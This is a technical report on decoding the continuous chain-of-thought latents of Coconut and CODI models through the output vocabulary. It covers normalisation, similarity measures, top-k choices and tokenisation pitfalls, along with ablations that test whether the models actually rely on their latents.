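# Reading continuous chain-of-thought vectors through the output vocabulary

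## How Coconut and CODI models reason in vectors

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between a question and its answer, for example "3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16". Writing out the steps tends to make models more accurate on problems that take several operations, and it lets people read the steps. A model using a continuous chain of thought instead produces a short series of vectors called latents. Each latent is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the model takes back in as its next input. People can't read latents directly, but the output layer that normally turns the model's vectors into words also works on latents, and the resulting words sometimes include intermediate results, such as the 8 in the example above.

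Two training methods, Coconut and CODI, produce most of the models that researchers have tried to read through the output vocabulary. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, December 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a different way to train much the same kind of model. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (2026) describes continuous methods as competitive on mathematics, with a loss of about 10% in performance. The experiments use small models, mainly GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and Llama 3.2 with one billion, on school arithmetic and synthetic logic puzzles. It is an open question how much carries over to large systems with broader training.

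### Feeding a hidden state back in place of a word

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has a table with one vector, called an embedding, for each token, and it starts by looking up the embedding of each input token. A stack of layers then updates the vector at each position, using attention to mix in information from earlier positions. The updated vector at any layer is called a hidden state. The last hidden state comes from the top layer and passes through a final normalisation, which controls its size.

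To pick the next token, the model multiplies the last hidden state by the unembedding matrix, a table with one row per token. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In the notation of Hao and colleagues:

$$H_t = \text{Transformer}(E_t), \qquad \mathcal{M}(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \text{softmax}(W h_t)$$

Here $E_t$ is the list of embeddings up to position $t$, $h_t$ is the last hidden state at that position, and $W$ is the unembedding matrix.

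Suppose "8" gets the top score. An ordinary model emits "8" and uses the embedding of "8" as its next input. That input is the same even if "6" scored almost as high. A latent reasoning model skips both steps and uses the hidden state $h_t$ itself as the next input. This is possible because hidden states and embeddings have the same length, 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 2,048 in the Llama model. The model then computes a new hidden state, feeds that back in, and repeats the process. A begin-of-thought token right after the question starts this loop, and an end-of-thought token returns the model to writing words. Every later position, including the ones that produce the answer, can attend to the latents as it would to words.

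Hao and colleagues tried using a classifier to determine when the latent phase ends, but a fixed number of latents worked about as well, so they used that instead. CODI also uses a fixed number. The usual setting is six, so a one-step problem and a five-step problem both get six latents, and the model must still produce any it doesn't need.

Replacing words with vectors also changes training. Choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step that blocks the gradient, the signal used to adjust each weight. The gradient can pass through a vector that is fed back directly, so training can use an error in the answer to adjust the computation behind every latent before it. Training is slower, though, because $n$ latents take $n + 1$ passes through the model, one after the other.

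### Coconut's staged training

Coconut starts from a model that writes its steps, then removes the steps from the front, one stage at a time. At stage $k$ the first $k$ written steps are gone and $k \times c$ latents stand in their place, where $c$ is a fixed number of latents per step. One of the arithmetic problems in Hao and colleagues' paper concerns a man who pays 100 dollars each time his grass grows from two inches to four, at half an inch a month, and the question is what he pays in a year. The written steps are 4 − 2 = 2, then 2 / 0.5 = 4, then 12 / 4 = 3, then 100 × 3 = 300. With $c = 2$, the setting for arithmetic, the model sees this problem in the following forms:

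| Stage | Latents | Text after the latents |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0 | all four equations, then the answer |
| 1 | 2 | the last three equations, then the answer |
| 2 | 4 | the last two equations, then the answer |
| 3 | 6 | 100 × 3 = 300, then the answer |
| Final | 6 | the answer alone |

The final stage adds no latents. It is included because some problems have more than three steps, and in those the six latents cover more steps than they would at two latents per step. On the logic puzzles, $c$ is 1 and there are six stages, so there are again six latents.

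The loss at every stage is the usual negative log-probability of the correct next token, but it covers only the text after the latents, not the question or the latents themselves. Training therefore shapes a latent only through its effect on later text, and Hao and colleagues stress that the objective does not train a latent to compress the step it replaced. In the grass problem at stage 1, the remaining text opens with 2 / 0.5, and that first 2 is the result of the missing step. The loss is the same whether the model stores the 2 in a latent or works it out again from the question when writing it.

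The method fails without the training stages. When Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 only on the last stage, it scored 14.4% on arithmetic, compared with 34.1% after the full schedule and 16.5% for a model that answers without any steps.

### CODI's three losses

Shen and colleagues suspected that the staging itself held Coconut back, since a model that forgets something at one stage carries the error into the next. CODI has no stages. It trains one set of weights on two tasks together. In the teacher task the model reads the question and learns to write the steps and the answer. In the student task it reads the same question, produces six latents, and learns to write the answer alone. A third loss ties the two together, and the total is a weighted sum:

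$$L = \alpha L_{\text{written}} + \beta L_{\text{latent}} + \gamma L_{\text{align}}$$

The first two terms, for the teacher task and the student task, are ordinary next-token losses. The third, a form of knowledge distillation, compares hidden states at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:", where the model is about to produce the first token of the answer:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{l=1}^{M} \left| \text{sg}[h^l_{\text{teacher}}] - h^l_{\text{student}} \right|$$

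$M$ is the number of layers, and the bars stand for the L1 distance, the sum of absolute differences. The symbol sg means "stop gradient", so this loss pulls the student's hidden state towards the teacher's without changing the teacher's. Because hidden states differ a lot in size from layer to layer, Shen and colleagues divide each layer's distance by the standard deviation of the teacher's values in the batch. All three weights are 1 for GPT-2, but $\gamma$ is 20 for the Llama model because the third loss is much smaller there.

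The idea is that at the colon the teacher has already attended to every written step, so its hidden state there reflects them, and a student that reaches the same state has done equivalent work without writing the steps. Shen and colleagues support this with a derivation in which the written steps add a shift to the hidden state at the colon. The derivation leaves out the softmax inside attention, so it is better taken as motivation than as proof. The ablation is more convincing, because without the third loss GPT-2 scores 24.5% on arithmetic instead of 43.7%, not far above the 19.1% of a model with no reasoning steps. It still learns to write steps well, but the skill does not transfer to the latents.

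Two smaller design choices matter for anyone who wants to read the latents later.

CODI removes the final reasoning step from the teacher's text. If the text ended with 8 + 16 = 24, the teacher could copy the 24 to the answer, and its hidden state at the colon would reflect copying instead of reasoning. Without that step, the text ends at 16 and the model has to do the last addition itself. Keeping the step lowers GPT-2's accuracy to 31.7%. Because of the cut, CODI's latents should not be expected to contain the final answer, and Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues report in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* that it is absent in their CODI model. Coconut does not make this cut.

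The other choice is a small network between one latent and the next. Coconut feeds the last hidden state back unchanged, while CODI first sends it through two linear layers with a nonlinearity between them, then through a layer normalisation, which rescales the result to a standard size. Shen and colleagues think this network helps the model tell latents from words. It adds little accuracy (42.5% without it), but it means every CODI latent has two versions, the hidden state that comes out of the model and the transformed vector that goes back in. Shen and colleagues decode the hidden state.

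### What training does and does not require of a latent

Neither Coconut nor CODI has a loss term that compares a latent with a token. Training never targets the embedding of "8", for example, or a high score for "8" in the output layer. Hao and colleagues leave the next-token distribution undefined at latent positions, though they note that one can still compute it as a probe. A latent could in principle hold its information in directions that the unembedding matrix ignores, without raising the training loss.

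Coconut and CODI both train on written steps, which probably makes their latents more word-like. A Coconut model learns to write equations immediately before its first latent stage. A CODI model writes equations throughout training, because its teacher task uses the same weights. Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is. Shen and colleagues say Coconut's loss encourages latents to behave like the tokens they replace, while Hao and colleagues, who designed the loss, describe it in the opposite way. Hao and colleagues are right about the loss as written, but its effect in practice could still be closer to what Shen and colleagues describe. Cywinski and colleagues chose to study CODI because they consider its natural-language prior relatively weak, but they also suspect that learning written and latent reasoning together leads the model to reason similarly in both.

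In one ablation, Shen and colleagues trained a student against a separate, frozen teacher, so the student never learned to write steps. Its accuracy dropped to 27.1%, and its latents no longer decoded to anything meaningful. When they added the writing task back, accuracy recovered to 42.2%. This suggests that readable latents depend on the model also learning to write, but the unreadable model was also a much worse reasoner, so the experiment can't show whether its latents became unreadable because it hadn't learned to write or because it reasoned poorly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, conclude from a larger study that success at reading Coconut and CODI may be an artifact of training on written traces, and that models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining may not give the same results.

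### The three sets of problems

GSM8k-Aug is the arithmetic set. It expands the training half of GSM8k, a collection of grade-school word problems, to 385,620 problems that GPT-4 helped to generate, and the reasoning steps contain equations and no prose. In one example, 30% of a company's 600 employees got a promotion and 10% a bonus, and the question is how many got neither. The gold trace, meaning the reference steps supplied with the problem, is:

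600 × 30 / 100 = 180
600 × 10 / 100 = 60
180 + 60 = 240
600 − 240 = 360

The numbers 180, 60 and 240 are intermediate values, which people look for in the latents. Since the models learn from traces that are almost all numbers and operators, a readout full of numbers is less surprising than it would be after training on ordinary prose. Testing uses the 1,319 problems of the original GSM8k test set.

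PrOntoQA is a true-or-false test about invented categories, with 9,000 training problems and 800 test problems. In a shortened example, the model is told that Stella is a zumpus, zumpuses are gorpuses, gorpuses are rompuses, rompuses are yumpuses, yumpuses are lorpuses, and lorpuses are floral. It must then judge the statement "Stella is not floral," which is false. The real problem scatters these sentences among some twenty others that don't lead to the answer. Every problem takes six steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that a shortcut also solves every problem. At each fork, one can move to the category with the most onward links of its own, which is roughly the one the text mentions most, so a model could score well by counting words.

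Hao and colleagues built ProsQA to make this kind of problem harder. Each problem describes a directed graph, with an average of 23 nodes and 36 links, and asks which of two endpoints can be reached. For example, the answer to "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" is lempus, because Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus. Each graph has a path from the starting point to the right answer, no path to the wrong one, and many side branches that lead elsewhere. Solutions take three to six steps. The set has 17,886 training problems and 500 test problems, and random guessing gets half of them right on average.

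### Numbering the latents

A model that takes in six latents produces seven vectors that can be decoded. The first comes out at the begin-of-thought token, before the model has taken in any latents. The last comes out at the position where the sixth latent goes in, but the model never receives it as an input because the end-of-thought token comes next. Authors number these vectors differently, and an error of one position can make a readable latent look empty. The rest of this report numbers them from latent 0 to latent 6, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe do in their tables of decoded tokens.

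| Latent | Input at that position | Hao and colleagues | Shen and colleagues | Cywinski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | begin-of-thought token | $h_i$ | begin-of-thought row | first |
| 1 | latent 0 | $h_{i+1}$ | $z_1$ | second |
| 2 | latent 1 | $h_{i+2}$ | $z_2$ | third |
| 3 | latent 2 | $h_{i+3}$ | $z_3$ | fourth |
| 4 | latent 3 | $h_{i+4}$ | $z_4$ | fifth |
| 5 | latent 4 | $h_{i+5}$ | $z_5$ | sixth |
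| 6 | latent 5 | $h_{i+6}$ | $z_6$ | seventh |

In CODI the vector in the second column passes through the small network on its way in.

For Coconut the mapping follows from the formula for the inputs during the latent phase, where $i$ is the position of the begin-of-thought token and $h_i$ is the first vector to go back in. (A second formula, for the inputs after the latent phase, lists one vector too many for the positions available; it looks like a slip.)

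Shen and colleagues' labels are easy to misread because $z_1$ names a position. The input at that position is latent 0, after it has passed through the network, and the output is latent 1. In their worked example, a man named Walt walks 4 miles on Monday, six times as many on Tuesday, and 41 in total by Wednesday. The steps are 4 × 6 = 24, 4 + 24 = 28 and 41 − 28 = 13. The 24 appears in the begin-of-thought row, which a reader who starts counting at $z_1$ would miss, and the 28 appears in row $z_2$. Latent 0 therefore holds the first intermediate value and latent 2 holds the second.

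Cywinski and colleagues locate the two intermediate values of their three-step problems in the "third and fifth" latent vectors. They count six vectors in their summary, but in the main text they explain that six iterations give seven vectors, the first at the begin-of-thought token. Under either count, the values are at latents 2 and 4, counting from 0, provided the six are the vectors fed back into the model. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's decoded tables show the same positions for a CODI model they trained on the same Llama base. On a problem with the steps 22 − 5 = 17 and 22 + 17 = 39, 17 appears at latent 2 and 39 at latent 4.

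## Computing the readout of a latent

Reading a latent takes no extra training and almost no computation. The model has already produced the vector, and its output layer can score every token in the vocabulary against it. The readout is the list of tokens in order of score. Computing it requires choosing which version of the vector to score, how to measure the match between the vector and a token, and how much of the list to keep. These choices can change which token ranks first.

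### From hidden state to ranked tokens

Let $x$ be the top layer's output vector at a latent's position, before the final normalisation. The logit lens turns $x$ into a readout in four steps.

1. Apply the final normalisation to get $h$. GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the numbers in $x$, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $g$ and adds a learned bias $b$:

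$$h = g \odot \frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\text{std}(x)} + b$$

Llama models use a simpler version, which divides $x$ by its root mean square and has a gain but no bias.

2. Multiply $h$ by the unembedding matrix. If $u_v$ is the row for token $v$, the token's score is the dot product $s_v = u_v \cdot h$.

3. Apply softmax to the scores:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{s_v}}{\sum_w e^{s_w}}$$

4. Sort the tokens and keep the top $k$.

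Softmax doesn't change the order of the tokens, so someone who only wants a ranked list can skip step 3. The step is needed when a paper reports the probability of a value.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe use this procedure. They point out that the model would choose a word in the same way if it were writing at that position. In their main text, they call the score a "normalized dot product", which a reader could mistake for a cosine similarity, but their appendix makes clear that they normalise the hidden state and use plain dot products for the ranking.

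### Normalising exactly once

The vector fed back into a Coconut model has already been normalised (step 1). Hao and colleagues note that this keeps the latents from growing too large as the loop repeats. A stored Coconut latent is therefore $h$, and its readout should start at step 2. Starting at step 1 would normalise it twice, multiplying every coordinate by its gain a second time. Since the gains differ between coordinates, this can change the token ranking.

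The mistake is easy to make with standard software. The Hugging Face versions of GPT-2 and Llama return a list of hidden states, one per layer, and only the last entry has passed through the final normalisation. Code that loops over the list has to normalise every entry except the last. A quick check is to compute the readout at an ordinary word position, where it should match the model's next-token scores.

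Shen and colleagues describe decoding CODI's last hidden state as the model would at an ordinary text position, which means applying one normalisation and then the output layer.

### The last layer or every layer

Shen et al. and Dilgren and Wiegreffe both decode only the last layer. This is a sensible default because training fits the unembedding matrix only to last-layer states. In Coconut, the last-layer state is also the model's next input vector.

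The formula works on the hidden state of any layer, though. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, write it for layer $\ell$ as

$$p^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}(U h^{(\ell)})$$

where $U$ is the unembedding matrix. In practice one usually puts the final normalisation in front of $U$, since lower-layer states have not been through it.

Reading every layer shows the layer at which a value first appears and can reveal information missing from the last layer's readout. Later positions attend to a latent's position at every layer, so a number present at layer 8 of GPT-2's 12 layers could affect the answer even if it has disappeared by layer 12. An empty last-layer readout is therefore only weak evidence that the model computed nothing at that position.

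Lower layers are harder to read because they may hold the same value in directions that don't match the unembedding matrix. A variant called the tuned lens corrects for this with a trained adjustment at each layer. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues applied the plain logit lens to five evenly spaced layers of QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, while it reasoned in ordinary text. The probability was spread over many tokens in the early and middle layers and sat almost entirely on one token in the last. So a readout spread over many tokens is normal in a middle layer and doesn't by itself mean that a model is weighing several options.

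Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, decode every layer and then average the probabilities over layers and test problems. They trained a three-layer CODI model on chains of modular arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the current value by a new number, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. On two-step problems, the average probability of the intermediate value is between 0.36 and 0.71, depending on the latent position. These averages don't show whether the value is decoded clearly at one layer or weakly at several. For example, a value with probability 1 at one layer and 0 at the other two averages 0.33, as does a value with probability 0.33 at all three. Listing the probabilities for each layer separately distinguishes these cases.

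### Before or after CODI's extra network

In CODI there is a choice between the hidden state $h$ and the vector that the small network makes from it. Call the second one $q$:

$$q = \text{LayerNorm}(\text{MLP}(h))$$

MLP here refers to the part of the network before its layer normalisation. Only $h$ matters for latent 6, because that latent is never fed back into the model.

For the logit lens, $h$ is a better choice than $q$, because the teacher task trains CODI's output layer to turn vectors like $h$ into tokens. Nothing in training connects $q$, which is an input vector, to the output layer, so it isn't clear what the scores would mean if $q$ were put through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix.

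It makes sense to compare $q$ with the input embeddings, because nearest-token decoding of $q$ tests whether the next position received something close to the embedding of a real token, such as "8". A match would be much more informative than the lack of one. If the network helps the model distinguish latents from words, as Shen and colleagues suspect, it would tend to move $q$ away from the token embeddings even when it preserves the number.

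### Dot product, cosine and distance

The logit lens measures the match between a latent and a token by a dot product. Nearest-token decoding uses either the cosine of the angle between the latent and the token's embedding $e_v$, or the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between them:

$$\text{by cosine: } \arg\max_v \frac{e_v \cdot h}{\|e_v\| \, \|h\|} \qquad\qquad \text{by distance: } \arg\min_v \|e_v - h\|$$

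The double bars stand for the length of a vector. For CODI inputs, $q$ takes the place of $h$.

An invented example in two dimensions shows how the measures can disagree. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "8" = (1, 0), "16" = (3, 3) and "the" = (0, 1), and the model uses these vectors both as embeddings and as rows of the unembedding matrix. The latents (2, 0.5) and (6, 1.5) point in the same direction, but the second is three times as long.

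| Latent | Measure | "8" | "16" | "the" | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | dot product | 2 | 7.5 | 0.5 | "16" |
| (2, 0.5) | cosine | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.24 | "8" |
| (2, 0.5) | distance | 1.12 | 2.69 | 2.06 | "8" |
| (6, 1.5) | dot product | 6 | 22.5 | 1.5 | "16" |
| (6, 1.5) | cosine | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.24 | "8" |
| (6, 1.5) | distance | 5.22 | 3.35 | 6.02 | "16" |

The latent (2, 0.5) points in almost the same direction as the embedding of "8" and is closest to it. But "16" has the largest dot product with the latent, because its embedding is more than four times as long. Softmax therefore gives "16" a probability of 99.5% and "8" only 0.4%. So a high probability in a readout doesn't guarantee that the latent resembles the token's embedding.

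The disagreement comes from how each measure treats the length of a token's vector. A dot product equals the two lengths multiplied together and then by the cosine, so a long token vector gets a higher score for the same angle. Cosine divides the length out. For distance, expanding the square gives

$$\|e_v - h\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - 2\left(e_v \cdot h - \tfrac{1}{2}\|e_v\|^2\right)$$

The term $\|h\|^2$ is the same for every token, so the nearest token is the one with the largest value of $e_v \cdot h - \tfrac{1}{2}\|e_v\|^2$. Ranking by distance is therefore ranking by dot product with a penalty for long token vectors. Lengthening the latent scales the dot product but not the penalty, so distance agrees with the dot product once the latent is long enough. In the example, the nearest token changes from "8" to "16" when the latent reaches about 1.55 times its original length.

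Decoding a latent by distance can be unreliable, because real latents can lie far from every token embedding, and the decoded token then depends partly on the latent's norm. Distance is better suited to measuring how far a latent lies from the nearest input token embedding.

Cosine is probably the better measure for comparing an input with real tokens. Each layer normalises a vector before using it, so the input's length has little effect on what the first layer computes from it. In GPT-2 the length still has some effect, because the model adds a position vector before the first normalisation. The dot product is the right measure for predicting which token the model would output at a position, because the output layer scores tokens that way.

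### Tied and separate matrices

Some models also use their embedding table as the unembedding matrix, and the two are then called tied. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B both tie them, which can be confirmed for Llama from its parameter count. Its layers hold about 970 million parameters and its embedding table about 263 million, which add up to the 1.23 billion that Meta reports. A second table would bring the total to about 1.5 billion. Most of the research on reading Coconut and CODI therefore concerns tied models.

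Larger models often have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, as Llama 3.1 8B does. The unembedding row for "8" determines which hidden states lead the model to write "8", while the embedding of "8" is the vector the layers receive afterwards. These two vectors can point in different directions, so the logit lens has to use the unembedding matrix, and nearest-token decoding of an input has to use the embedding matrix.

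Some researchers draw a stronger conclusion from tying. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues write that GPT-2's tied matrices justify treating the logit lens as a measure of cosine similarity. Dilgren and Wiegreffe make a similar claim in passing while discussing CoLaR, another latent reasoning model. In one example, CoLaR's latents had a high cosine similarity to the embeddings of gold-trace tokens.

Cosine similarity and the dot product can rank tokens differently even when the matrices are tied. In the two-dimensional example, which uses tied matrices, cosine ranks "8" first and the dot product ranks "16" first. Tying means that both measures compare the latent with the same vectors, but the rankings are guaranteed to match only if those vectors also have the same length, which tying doesn't ensure.

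The final normalisation doesn't make the claim true either, because it changes only the latent, not the token vectors. Llama's version, with every gain set to 1, turns both (2, 0.5) and (6, 1.5) into roughly (1.37, 0.34). The latents now have the same length, but "16" still scores 5.14 and "8" only 1.37.

This doesn't undermine the results in either paper, since both decode latents through the output layer and so use dot products. But it matters when comparing those results with cosine similarities from other work, because the two measures can give different tokens for the same latent. How often this happens in a given model depends on how much the lengths of its token vectors vary, which is quick to compute.

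### How many tokens to keep

Dilgren and Wiegreffe decode the latents for a problem in which Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In their Coconut model based on GPT-2, the top token is 30 at latent 1, 40 at latent 4 and 70 at latent 6. At the other latents it is a formatting marker, such as the one that comes before the answer. With $k = 1$, the readout therefore shows all three results but not the numbers multiplied in the first two steps.

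Those numbers appear at $k = 3$. The second and third tokens are 3 and 10 at latent 0, and 5 and 8 at latent 3, in each case one latent position before their product. Increasing $k$ to 10 adds 30 at latent 0, in tenth place, but also adds 300 at latent 1 and 370 at latent 6, which have no role in the problem. A longer list includes weaker traces of the computation, but also more numbers that only look similar.

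Shen and colleagues use $k = 5$ and count an intermediate value as decoded if it is among the top five tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe use $k = 10$ when they search for complete gold traces, because in three of their four arithmetic models the top ten tokens cover at least 90% of the probability on the median validation problem. For the fourth, CODI on Llama 3.2 1B, it takes the top 5,000 tokens to cover as much. They kept $k = 10$ for that model so that the four would be comparable, so its readouts leave out much more of the distribution. A number can still rank first in such a readout even though its probability is low.

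In a different experiment, Dilgren and Wiegreffe reconstruct the steps without looking at the gold trace. They take the highest-ranked integer among the ten tokens as the latent's value. If there is no integer, the latent has no value. Like $k = 1$, this has the advantage of giving a single guess that can be wrong, but it ignores the words and formatting markers that often rank first. They need a single guess because they change a number in the question and check whether the decoded value changes to match.

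With a large $k$, almost any number may appear somewhere in the list. To test for this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched each problem's latents for five traces taken from other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of the five only 2% to 8% of the time, depending on the model and the search settings, far less often than they found the problem's own trace. So $k = 10$ is not too large when the target is a whole trace. A single value is easier to find by chance than a multi-step trace, which requires several numbers in a suitable order. Counts of single values at $k = 10$ therefore need a separate check, for example with intermediate values taken from other problems.

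The same number can also appear more than once in the list. In one of their CODI readouts, the top two tokens at latent 0 are both 60. These are almost certainly "60" with and without a leading space, which GPT-2 treats as different tokens. A top-5 list may therefore contain only three or four distinct numbers, so it makes sense to merge duplicates before counting.

Some researchers shorten the list by leaving out tokens that can't be answers. Liang and Pan decode into a distribution over the possible values in their arithmetic task, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues rescale the probabilities so that the entities in a logic puzzle add up to 1. This makes it easy to see which candidate is ahead, but it can also make a faint signal look strong. In the two-dimensional example, "8" has a probability of 0.4% for the latent (2, 0.5), but if "8" and "the" were the only candidates, the same scores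 would give it 82%. A rescaled probability should be reported with the original one, or at least with the total probability of all the candidates before rescaling.

### Numbers and names that take several tokens

The output layer scores single tokens, but many numbers take more than one. How a number splits depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer splits numbers irregularly. Numbers such as 1440 and 2100 are single tokens in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's readouts, while many other four-digit numbers split. The Llama 3 tokenizer cuts digits into groups of up to three, so 1440 becomes "144" followed by "0". If a latent in a Llama 3 model held 1440 in the form the output layer uses to write it, the top token would be "144", and a reader couldn't tell whether the latent held 1440 or 144.

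The first token is even less informative for decimals, since every decimal between 0 and 1 begins with "0". When Dilgren and Wiegreffe search for gold traces, they use the first non-zero integer token to represent the entire number, so 0.5 counts as found if "5" is in the readout. This lets them keep problems with decimals in the analysis, but it produces some false matches, because a latent that holds 5 for some other reason also counts as holding 0.5.

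Percentages can cause errors in the opposite direction. One test problem starts with 120 watermelons, 30% of which are ready for harvest. The gold trace has 30% as 30/100, so the search looks for both 30 and 100. The readout of a Coconut model contains 30 but not 100, so the search fails. The model still answered correctly, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe think its 30 probably stands for 30%.

The other common response is to filter the problems. For the experiment that changes numbers in the question, Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept only problems whose numbers are all single tokens and all different. The numbers have to differ so that it is clear which one to change. The filter left 460 of the 1,319 test problems (35%). Filtering avoids the ambiguity, but it keeps the problems best suited to the method, so a success rate measured on them probably overstates how well the method would do on the full set.

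Operators rarely appear in readouts, even though each is a single token and so can't be split. Shen and colleagues saw symbols such as "×" and "−" between the intermediate values in some CODI readouts, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe found operators so seldom that they left them out of their search. A readout therefore tends to give numbers without the operations that link them. An 8 could come from 3 + 5 or from 2 × 4, and the reader has to work out which from the question and the other latents.

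The invented names in the logic puzzles, such as "lempus", also split into several tokens. Hao and colleagues score a name by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. They can do this because they let Coconut write its next step in words after one or two latents, so the model receives the first token of a name before it scores the second. At a latent position, the model receives a vector instead of tokens, and the readout scores each token as if it came next. The readout can therefore show that the first token of a name ranks highly, but other names may begin with the same token.

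## Checking that the model needs its latents

A latent can hold a readable number that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. The model processes the whole question before it produces latent 0, and the positions that generate the answer can attend to the question directly. The latents may therefore duplicate work the model has already done. Cywinski and colleagues saw signs of this in their CODI model, which could partly compute the intermediate values and the final answer while reading the question. If the latents do duplicate earlier work, a correct readout of 8 at latent 2 does little to explain how the model solved the problem.

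Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, show that a model can depend less on its latent positions even when they are more readable. They trained GPT-2 on Coconut's schedule but replaced the latents with learned tokens that are the same for every problem, so the model doesn't feed its hidden states back as inputs. Readouts at those positions matched intermediate values from the gold trace more often overall than CODI's readouts did. Yet removing the tokens lowered arithmetic accuracy only from 26.4% to 21.4%, while removing CODI's latents lowered it from 41.8% to 25.6%. They conclude that researchers should test whether latents affect the answer before trying to read them.

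### Stopping the latents early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the latent phase short by inserting the end-of-thought token after zero to five latents. They compare each resulting answer with the model's final answer after all six latents, whether or not that final answer is correct. Suppose a model answers 12, 15, 24, 18, 24, 24 and 24 after zero to six latents. Its "first match" comes at two latents, where it first gives its final answer of 24. Its "stable match" comes at four, because the answer no longer changes after that.

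On GSM8k-Aug with GPT-2, the first match comes on average after 54.4% of the latents for Coconut (3.3 of six) and 44.2% for CODI (2.7 of six). The stable match comes later, at 69.0% for Coconut and 53.6% for CODI. The Llama 3.2 1B models need fewer latents, with first matches at 19.5% for Coconut and 30.9% for CODI.

Individual problems vary widely around these averages. For Coconut on Llama, the mean is 19.5% and the standard deviation is 30 points. Because the first match can only occur after a whole number of latents, these figures imply that the model needed no latents on at least 40% of the problems.

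On the logic sets, the average first match is at most 2.5%. On every ProsQA problem, Coconut on GPT-2 gave the same answer with no latents as with six, whereas random guesses would agree with the full run only about half the time. These models are fine-tuned, but small models trained on ProsQA from scratch can behave differently.

If stopping the latents early doesn't change the answer, the model didn't need the missing ones. A changed answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost information or may be in an unfamiliar situation. Coconut, for example, is never trained to answer straight after the question, even at its initial training stage.

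The unreviewed model card *Qwen3-8B · CODI multi-hop recall*, a documentation page on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, describes a model that answers questions such as which country one reaches after several border crossings. Its developers left direct answers out of the training. Without latents, the model's accuracy on the country questions fell from 97% to 0, as if it depended on them completely. But when the developers trained the model again on nearly the same data, the new version answered the familiar questions without any latents. Retrained models scored only 11% to 19% on border questions they hadn't seen. The card concludes that the models had memorised the answers, and that whether they could produce them without latents was an accident of training.

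Removing latents can even raise accuracy. Aswal and colleagues trained a variant of Coconut on GPT-2 that mixed examples from different stages throughout training, and its arithmetic score rose from 30.8% to 39.1% when the latents were removed. The mixed training may have kept the model writing steps when it has no latents, since 39.1% is close to the 41.9% scored by their model that always writes its steps. Anyone running this test should therefore check that the model answers immediately, without writing steps first.

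Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, count a problem as solved by step $k$ if stopping at any point up to $k$ gives the correct answer. On GSM8k this count often keeps rising up to the sixth latent. But the count can never fall, and each extra stopping point is another chance to be right, so the rise is weaker evidence that the model needs its latents than a match that appears late and then holds.

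### Replacing latents with averages

Early stopping removes both the contents of the latents and the extra positions where the model can compute. To separate these effects, Dilgren and Wiegreffe keep all six positions but replace the latent at each one with the average for that position over the validation problems. The average keeps what the latents at that position have in common and removes most of what is specific to each problem.

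Replacing the vector that the model feeds back is the test that best fits a last-layer readout. The last layer's output vector can affect later positions only when it is fed back, so replacing it at that point removes the only way it can influence the answer.

On GSM8k-Aug, using the averages lowered accuracy by between 5.8 and 31.5 percentage points. The table shows the resulting scores beside those from Aswal and colleagues, who removed the latents altogether. The two teams trained most of their models separately, so their full scores differ.

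| Model | Dilgren and Wiegreffe: own latents | Average latents | Aswal and colleagues: own latents | No latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 33.1% | 7.1% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 42.2% | 10.7% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 35.7% | 29.9% | 33.2% | 12.1% |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | 56.0% | 31.0% | 44.6% | 23.5% |

Coconut on Llama loses little accuracy when averages replace its latents, but a lot when the latents are removed. One explanation is that it uses the extra positions for computation but makes little use of the vectors it feeds back. Fixed tokens can help in this way. When Aswal and colleagues removed the learned tokens from the Llama version of their model, its accuracy fell from 26.8% to 3.9%, although some of that loss may come from the unfamiliar format. If this explanation is right, the last-layer readouts of Coconut on Llama are a poor guide to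 how it gets most of its answers.

CODI on GPT-2 does worse with average latents than with none, so an average latent is not a neutral filler. It may bias the model towards typical numbers that are wrong for the problem. The 31.5-point loss therefore probably comes from both missing information and interference.

On PrOntoQA and ProsQA, replacing the latents with averages changes accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Latents could still make the model more confident in an answer it would give anyway, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tracked the probability of the final answer as they added latents. This probability stayed near 1 throughout on the two logic datasets but rose on GSM8k-Aug.

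Aswal and colleagues object to treating such latents as unused, since a model may have several ways to reach the same answer and switch to another when one is removed. They amplified the directions in Coconut's ProsQA latents that most affect the loss, and at high strengths this changed more answers than amplifying random directions did. But they amplified by factors of up to 100, which can produce vectors unlike any the model makes itself. The latents can therefore influence an answer, but the experiment doesn't measure how much they do so in a normal run.

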